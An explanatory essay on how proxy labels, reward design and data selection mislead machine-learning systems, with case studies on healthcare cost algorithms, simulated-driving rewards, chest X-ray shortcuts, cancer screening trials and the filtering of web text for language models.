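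Comparing labels doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records. Sometimes none of the candidates is suitable. *proxymate* (2026) describes a method that Meta uses to check the proxies in its products. In two applications Meta rejected every candidate, and so avoided using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

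Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients whom care management would help most. A nurse may do more for someone whose diabetes is just getting out of control than for someone near the end of life, though hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most. Finding out who benefits most would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme. Measuring illness also requires judgment, because a count of conditions gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure unless someone decides how much worse heart failure is.

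### Whether practice has changed

Among American hospitals using machine learning, 45% checked all or most of their models for bias in 2023 and 56.9% did in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025). The share checking accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%. These figures do not show how many hospitals compared their models with anything other than the label used in training.

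Predicted cost still has advocates. An undated trade article in HIT Consultant recommends it as a "practical proxy for clinical severity" for choosing the 5% of members who should receive intensive help, on the grounds that expected cost correlates strongly with complexity. That correlation also held for the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, has a harder version of the problem. More than half of its members belong to private plans, which the government pays according to each member's expected spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that the payment formula is trained on past spending, and that these plans account for more than $450 billion a year. Cost is a natural label here because the government is trying to pay what care will cost. But if a group received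 too little care in the past, the formula will predict low spending for them, and the government will pay their plans less.

Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested two changes on data from 4.4 million members. One included fairer spending targets for minority groups when fitting the formula, and the other adjusted the formula's predictions afterwards. Both met the targets without making the formula fit spending worse overall, but someone still had to decide what fair spending on each group would be.

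### How many kilometres are worth a crash?

Optum took its objective from a column of existing data. In reinforcement learning, designers often write the reward by hand and must decide how much each good or bad outcome counts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars, and examined ten of them closely.

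The paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA used a reward that gave a car 1 point for every metre of progress. It subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points for ending up entirely in the wrong lane. A crash that incurred both penalties therefore cancelled out about two metres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that drove well and then crashed halfway scored about 500, while a parked car scored 0.

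Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before its average score fell to that of a parked car. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed and $G$ is the total reward for a trip, the break-even point is where

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

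One of these two rewards was for crossing a road junction, a trip of about 20 metres. The car lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for arriving. A successful four-second trip scored 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway scored −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit scored −1. The equation then gives

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835$$

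That is about 5.06 successful trips for every crash. Adding the half trip before the crash gives 5.56 trips of 20 metres each, or about 110 metres. A car that drives farther than this between crashes scores higher under this reward than a parked one, even if it crashes every 120 metres.

The other reward broke even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. The cars were simulated, one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and the exact distances depend on assumptions about routes and speeds. Still, all nine rewards broke even at a higher crash rate than the one estimated for these drunk teenagers.

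Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. Early in training, a driving model crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too high, it learns to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that rewards containing only a collision penalty produced cars that barely moved. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the driving improves.

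They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. This risks running into Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One simulated racing car kept to the centre of the track even where that was not the best line. Keeping to the centre can be a good sign of careful driving until a program is trained to maximise it. Medical bills had a different problem, because they were a biased measure of need even before anyone used them to rank patients.

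Progress towards the destination has a similar weakness. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would prefer the second. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such adjustment can remove obvious faults but miss those that appear only in situations nobody tried.

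Some newer reward functions still penalize crashes only lightly. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, after which it may drive on. Arriving after one crash scores 0.25, more than the 0 for staying put. Under the stricter reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), any collision during a 3.2-second stretch of driving replaces the reward for the whole stretch with −5, so progress made in those seconds cannot offset the penalty.

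## Chest X-rays: how the choice of images misled diagnostic models

Optum's algorithm went wrong because its developers chose a poor label, but a diagnostic model can fail even when every label is correct if its training images are poorly chosen. If most pictures of sick people come from one hospital and most pictures of healthy people from another, a model can score well by recognising the hospital. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. It predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, so it may stop working when the model is used elsewhere.

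### Reading the corner of the image

Suppose two hospitals, Northgate and Riverside, each supply 1,000 chest X-rays to train a model that detects pneumonia. At Northgate 900 of the patients have pneumonia, and at Riverside 100 do. Northgate's technicians place a small metal letter in the corner of every image, and Riverside's do not. A model that uses only the corner would label everyone at Northgate ill and everyone at Riverside healthy. It would be right about 900 patients at each hospital, or 90% overall. At a third hospital, half the patients have pneumonia. Whether that hospital marks all its images with the letter or none, the model would give every patient the same diagnosis and be right about 50% of them.

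Developers usually test a model on images they held back from training. If they hold back a random fifth of this collection, about 180 of Northgate's 200 test patients and about 20 of Riverside's 200 will have pneumonia, so the corner-reading model will again score about 90%. A random split can reveal that a model has memorised individual images, but not that it relies on the metal letter, because the letter goes with pneumonia in the test images too. The test could even favour the worse model. A model that read the lungs and diagnosed 80% of patients correctly at every hospital would score 10 points lower than the corner-reading model on this test, but 30 points higher at Hillview.

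Scoring each hospital separately is more revealing, provided the measure gives no credit for knowing how common the disease is. The usual choice is the *area under the curve*, or AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a random ill patient} > \text{score of a random healthy patient})$$

Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The corner-reader has an AUC of 0.90 on the pooled images but only 0.5 within either Northgate or Riverside alone.

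### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each model's AUC on patients it had not seen.

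| Training images | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sets looks excellent when tested on the pooled images, but much more ordinary when tested on either hospital's images alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient gave an AUC of 0.861.

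The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced its predictions highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the source, though. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of those regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

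A network could also tell X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards, without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers learned only by looking through the images by hand that the emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for one hospital could learn to predict it from where the X-ray was taken.

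To test whether networks that could recognise a hospital also used it to diagnose pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's patients and 0.1% of the NIH's had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that networks used the hospital to make diagnoses, because the researchers changed only how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia.

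The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals also did better on Indiana's images than either of the other networks, so pooling may have helped somewhat, though far less than one might conclude from its score of 0.931. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates probably came from labelling, because Mount Sinai's images counted as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

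### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from journal articles and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH archive that Zech and colleagues had used. In an account by their computer science department (Allen School, 2021), Janizek called this "worst-case confounding", because a model can succeed by recognising which collection an image came from, without learning anything about the disease. Scoring each collection separately would not help, because neither contains both kinds of patient.

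The team also trained models on images from a single region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Both kinds of model had AUCs above 0.99 on held-back images from their own sources. When each was tested on the other's dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so roughly half of their advantage over guessing disappeared.

To find the cues, the researchers then made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a separate system to make negative images resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This system changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but it also added and removed markers.

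Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The model still rated the COVID-19 image as almost certainly positive without its marker, so it was also using other cues.

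The performance of simpler networks fell just as much on outside images. The drop also remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling does not explain it.

Such mistakes were common. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers on COVID-19 imaging from the first nine months of 2020 and reviewed the 61 that met their standards of documentation. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen papers took their comparison patients from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. Others used what the reviewers call "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from existing collections and released under a new name, so the same image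 could appear in both the training and test sets. One team tested its model on supposedly outside data that included the model's training images.

These results describe models from 2020, few of which could have harmed patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### What a test at another hospital can show

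Testing a model at other hospitals exposes cues that exist only where it was trained, such as Northgate's metal letter, but can miss cues that hospitals share. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without them. A model that relied on drains could do well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have just arrived in the emergency department, who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at outside hospitals, so even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76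 may be partly due to shortcuts.

A poor result at another hospital is also hard to interpret, because that hospital may have patients in whom the disease is less obvious, or may label its images differently. Performance can change even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that, at a single institution, a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set that ran almost a year longer.

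The most direct fix is to collect better images. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. Developers can also train a model to ignore a known misleading cue. Janizek and Erion did this with the direction of the X-ray beam in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), and improved results at outside hospitals. For microscope slides of tissue, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a method that cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Such methods cannot correct the COVID-19 collections, because removing every trace of the source would also remove the difference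 between ill and healthy patients.

Shortcuts remain a problem in newer and larger models. Pedersen and colleagues found signs of them in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports, although its AUC for collapsed lungs was only slightly higher on images with drains (0.840) than on those without (0.812). Checking for shortcuts also requires good labels. The researchers looked at five images labelled as having no drain and saw drains in three.

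*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 153 pairs of medical models on 2,500 chest X-rays. An image's source dataset explained 48% of the variation in how closely the models agreed about it, and its medical findings explained 10%. The source evidently has a large effect on how these models represent an image, though they could still diagnose it correctly.

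### Patients nobody tested

Hospital records also contain another kind of selection, called *selective labels*, in which developers know the outcome only for patients whom someone chose to test. Suppose 1,000 people with a cough have chest X-rays, and 100 of them have lung cancer. Doctors order a CT scan, a more detailed image, for the 200 whose X-rays look most suspicious, and they find 80 cancers. The other 20 cancers are among the 800 people who had no scan.

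If a developer trains the model only on the scanned patients, 40% of the patients it learns from will have cancer, four times the true rate, and none will have the cancers that doctors overlook. She could instead label the other 800 patients as healthy, but 20 of those labels would be wrong and would teach the model that faint signs of cancer are normal.

The same gap distorts testing. In this example, model A imitates the doctors closely, while model B is better at faint signs:

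| | Cancers found among the 80 known | Cancers found among the 20 unknown | Share found, as measured | True share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 | 2 | 95% | 78% |
| Model B | 72 | 14 | 90% | 86% |

The developer would choose A, although B finds eight more cancers. If she had labelled the unscanned patients as healthy, B's 14 extra discoveries would count as false alarms. More records from the same doctors would only make her more confident in the wrong choice. People like Ruth, who can't easily get to appointments, are also more likely to go unscanned.

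Real evaluations face similar limits. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an AI system in Greater Manchester, used in one particular way, flagged 95.87% of lung cancers. But all 1,282 patients in the cancer group had abnormalities visible on their X-rays. UCLH BRC, a research centre that supported a different trial, writes in its summary of that trial, *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, that X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers. If the system flagged 95.87% of those and missed the rest, it would find about 77% of all lung cancers.

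*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial in full. An AI system and the usual hospital staff both assessed 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts, and experts reviewed most of the 28,261 on which they disagreed. A review of disagreements cannot find a cancer that both the AI and the staff missed, but the researchers also followed patients for months afterwards. They learned of 558 lung cancers, including 33 in people whose X-rays both had called normal. Half of those 33 people waited 177 days or more for a diagnosis. Some of their cancers may have been impossible to see on the original X-ray.

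### A randomised trial of breast screening

The strongest success in medical imaging comes from mammography, the use of X-rays to screen for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is standard practice. In the other, an AI system assigned each woman's images to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

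Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result, so the gain did not come from raising more false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites an earlier analysis of 80,033 women in the trial, in which AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.3%.

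The percentages depend on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. The trial has not yet established how many of the additional cancers would have harmed the women, or whether finding them saved lives.

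A stored test set can show how well a model's answers match old diagnoses, but a hospital needs to know how using the system would affect its patients, which also depends on whether radiologists trust its correct warnings and reject its false ones. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average in age, risk and the machines that took their images, so a large difference between them was probably due to the AI. A system that only recognised machines would have given radiologists little help in telling which women had cancer. The researchers also tracked outcomes for women whom the screening had cleared, which greatly reduced the problem of selective labels.

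The trial tested one system within Sweden's screening programme, so the result could differ where radiologists work differently or the machines are unfamiliar. Better reading also does not always help patients sooner. In the English lung cancer trial, hospitals used AI to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days. The typical wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients with cancer still waited 44 days for a diagnosis, compared with 46 on other days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza attributed this to the steps after the report, such as booking a CT scan and a clinic appointment, which the AI had not changed.

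## Filtering web text: how cleaning changes what language models learn from

The X-ray models went wrong because of the images their developers collected. Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and their developers start by collecting almost any text. Many use Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of the web, and make most of their choices afterwards, when they decide what to remove.

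People who build datasets from web crawls have to throw away a great deal, because a crawl is full of menus, privacy notices, placeholder text and pornography. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a well-known dataset built from the April 2019 crawl. The crawl's English pages contained 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the finished dataset contained 156 billion, or about 11%.

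### Extracting the text

A web page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and an extraction program has to separate the article from the menus around it. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors on the same crawl, then applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on standard language tests, so a developer would have had little reason to think the choice of extractor mattered.

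The choice of program for extracting text from web pages can affect how well a model answers questions about tables. One extractor, jusText, keeps blocks that look like ordinary prose and generally drops tables. Li and colleagues trained models on mixtures in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then asked them questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on jusText's version of those pages scored 1.6%, while the one trained on the version from another extractor, resiliparse, scored 11.9%.

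An existing open model, DCLM-7B, nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on standard tests (56.0 against 56.5) but scored only 5.0 on tables, against Llama's 29.3. The researchers repeated the last stage of its training with well-extracted tables and blended the new weights with the old. The blended model's table score rose to 22.4, and its standard score fell only slightly, to 55.7.

Text extraction can also easily damage computer code, because indentation is part of the program in languages such as Python. *AICC* (2025) compared extracted code with the original on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A new extractor that uses a trained model scored 0.91, while the older extractors trafilatura and resiliparse scored 0.13 and 0.06.

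### Identifying the language

The next program estimates which language each page is in, so that developers can keep only English pages or sort pages by language. C4 includes only pages to which the program assigned at least a 0.99 probability of being English. This strict threshold removes text in other languages but probably also some English, because these programs are less accurate on social media posts and non-standard varieties.

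Filtering by language is harder for small languages, because even a low error rate on other pages can produce more wrong labels than right ones. Suppose 100 pages in a crawl of a million are in a small language. A language identifier labels 95 of them correctly but gives the same label to 0.1% of the other pages, or about 1,000. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 pages with that label, or 9%, are then in the right language. On a test set with equal numbers of pages inside and outside the language, about 99.9% of the pages given that label would be in the right language.

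*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset, explains that the danger of misidentifying a text's language is greatest when a small language has a large relative, because the two share many common letter sequences. Some sentences have no single right label because they are correct in more than one language. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example "Je to obrovský problém", which means "It is a huge problem" in both Czech and Slovak.

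Developers can check pages against a list of words typical of a small language, and language identifiers are improving. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports a new identifier that raised the score on a test of closely related varieties from 0.53 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. But a review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), says the usual filtering still removes text in minority dialects and small languages.

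### Removing duplicates

The same licence agreement or news story can appear on thousands of sites, and a model that sees it thousands of times may memorise it. Removing copies can reduce this risk, but removing more of them does not always improve the model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing near-copies within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens. The paper then tests four ways of removing repeated pages or lines across all the crawls. These discarded between 71.5% and 85% of the remaining tokens, and every resulting model was worse. One possible reason is that a page found in many crawls is one somebody thought worth keeping online.

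By contrast, removing duplicates helped in a small, specialised collection. *Primus* (2025) describes a set of cybersecurity pages that shrank from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion after deduplication. A model trained on the smaller set clearly beat one trained on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the result shows that duplicates were taking the place of more useful pages.

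### Word blocklists

C4's builders also deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which someone had compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes "sex", so a medical article that used the word once would be deleted. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step and compared the two versions.

When researchers grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In small samples checked by hand, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

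The researchers then estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. To see what such rates do, suppose a dialect makes up 5% of a collection, and a filter removes 42% of it and 6% of everything else. The dialect's new share is

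$$\frac{5 \times 0.58}{5 \times 0.58 + 95 \times 0.94} = \frac{2.9}{92.2} \approx 3.1\%$$

The 5% figure is invented. African American English made up 0.07% of pages in the finished C4. Based on the removal rates, its share was about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The blocklist removed much of this text, but its scarcity was mostly due to earlier filters, what the crawler had collected, or a dialect model that may not recognise the dialect outside Twitter.

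*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer text by applying four filters, including C4's list, to sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It matched 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The comparison leaves out every sentence that passed all four filters, so these figures are not removal rates for the whole web. The pattern also depended on the filter. A list of racist and misogynist slurs matched a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about people who are not transgender.

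The same four filters also missed a lot of text they were meant to catch. A word list cannot detect an insult that uses none of the listed words. Of the sentences that none of the filters flagged, a separate safety model marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

### Quality classifiers

A page can be clean and in English but still not worth learning from. To find better pages, developers often train a *quality classifier*, a small model that scores each page, and keep only the high-scoring pages. The score is a proxy for usefulness, and what it measures depends on the examples the classifier learned from.

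OpenAI trained the quality classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

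Each effect was modest. Average scores were one percentage point higher where house prices were double, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. But the effects add up. By the study's estimates, articles from a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than those from a school in a wholly rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. These factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools, though, and subject mattered more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food.

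The scores also barely reflected some ordinary ideas of quality. News sites that fact-checkers rated unreliable scored about as well as reliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below both Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction.

Many newer filters instead learn from a language model's ratings. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those ratings with little enough computation to score the whole web. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this filter and two similar ones from Nvidia. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information.

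The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages for the other two filters rose more. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the pages failed originally but passed after rewriting. Some may have deserved a better score because they became clearer, but the scores evidently depend on style as well as content. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Science pages scored well above many others even before rewriting.

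The original ratings were part of the problem. When people rated 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made the most difference, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

### Telling cleaned datasets apart

Cleaning seems to do more than remove rubbish, since datasets made from the same crawls can still be told apart. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which dataset a passage came from. Choosing among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, although developers had made all three from Common Crawl by similar steps. On the easier choice between C4 and FineWeb, the model was right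 about 88% of the time and two machine learning researchers 63%.

Formatting was a large part of the difference. Removing line breaks, bullet points and other formatting lowered accuracy on C4 and FineWeb from 87.4% to 72.4%. A simpler method that used only how often each word appeared still reached 63.5%, so the vocabularies differed too.

A language model's writing also carries these traces of how its training text was cleaned. Mansour and Heckel generated 8,192 passages from each of three public models, which had been trained on different cleaned datasets, starting each passage from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the passages to the right dataset, almost the same as its 89.76% on the original text. Two of these datasets had been through strong quality filters and were easier to recognise than C4 or FineWeb. The classifier identified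 the dataset behind a model's writing much as the X-ray networks identified the hospital an image came from, but this does not by itself show that the differences do any harm.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

To measure harm or benefit, Mansour and Heckel trained identical small models on each dataset and tested them on other text. They used *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The table shows four of the datasets and an equal mixture of all seven in the study. WikiText-103 consists of good Wikipedia articles, and Paloma covers varied writing, including tweets, Reddit posts, code and academic papers.

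| Training text | FineWeb-Edu | WikiText-103 | Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 31.4 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| FineWeb | 28.9 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 23.7 | 45.4 | 66.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 28.9 | 46.3 | 42.2 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 26.4 | 42.7 | 41.2 |

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that passed the educational filter. Training on it improved predictions of educational pages but made predictions of everyday writing much worse, so the cleaning itself created a gap between the training data and real-world text. DCLM-Baseline was also filtered by a quality classifier, but training on it gave far better results on Paloma than training on FineWeb. Its classifier was trained on Reddit explanations and chatbot-style answers, which may be closer to what Paloma contains. The mixture did best on both benchmarks, so a developer can reduce the harm from one filter by combining datasets that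 were filtered differently.

Strict filtering can clearly raise scores on exam-style tests. Li and colleagues compared models trained on the top 18% and the top 11% of pages by quality score. The stricter filter raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, from 47.4 to 52.9. On a broader set of language tests, the scores were almost equal, at 47.1 and 47.4. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

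*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) reports that models usually answered more science questions correctly as filtering became stricter. But with most sets of good examples, the models eventually became worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The paper concludes that the explanation developers commonly give for such gains, that the filter finds pages like the good examples, is only partly true.

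The reason lies in what the classifier computes. If $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is how common a kind of page is among the good examples and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Suppose news reports make up 10% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while physics tutorials make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. News reports score 0.5 and physics tutorials 0.91. A strict filter keeps the tutorials and drops the news, although news is ten times as common among the good examples. The filter works largely by removing text that is typical of the web. This often helps on exam questions, but it could hurt a model that people will use to read ordinary web pages.

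Blocklists and toxicity filters can also be useful. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing toxic text made a model's output less harmful, though its benchmark scores also fell. A company building a children's reading tutor might accept lower scores in exchange for less harmful output.

### Auditing what a filter discards

A developer can't tell from the finished dataset what filtering removed, but can find out by keeping the discarded pages and having people read a random sample of them. C4's blocklist, for example, removed about 30 million pages. If readers judged 200 pages in a random sample of 500 worth keeping, then an estimated 40% of the removed pages, or 12 million, were worth keeping, give or take about 1.3 million.

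The sample has to be random for its results to apply to the whole dataset. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. But the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so that percentage can't be used as an estimate for a whole dataset. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

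Next she can compare removal rates between groups, as Dodge and colleagues did for dialects. It is often hard to know who wrote a page, so *AboutMe* (2024) uses the descriptions that people and organisations publish about themselves on their websites.

Measuring how much a filter harms a model takes more than counting the pages it removes. A researcher has to train two models, one with the filter and one without, and test both on the kind of writing the filter removes most. Dodge and colleagues expected C4's blocklist to make models worse at handling text from minority groups, but they did not run this experiment. Training full-size models for such a test is expensive, though small models like Mansour and Heckel's can give an early warning. Most companies do not disclose the training data for their leading models, so outsiders can audit only open datasets.

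### Cleaning the test as well

Developers also clean test sets, which changes what a score means. The most obvious reason is that some answers are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong.

Such errors can, in principle, make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose 33 of 1,000 test images have wrong labels. Model A identifies 980 images correctly, including the 33 mislabeled ones, so it scores 947. Model B identifies only 950 correctly, but it has learned the same mistakes from its training data and repeats all 33 wrong labels, so it scores 983. Correcting the labels would put A ahead, 980 to 950. In the ten real test sets, the ranking of models stayed the same after correction.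 Benchmarks for computer code also contain faulty tasks.

Another good reason to clean web text is that it can contain copies of test answers. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the answers to several tests and found 15.5% of the reference summaries in one news test and 24.9% of those in a test based on Reddit posts. A model trained on C4 could score well on these tests by remembering summaries it had seen in training. Removing those examples from the test might lower the model's score, but the score would better measure its ability to summarise.

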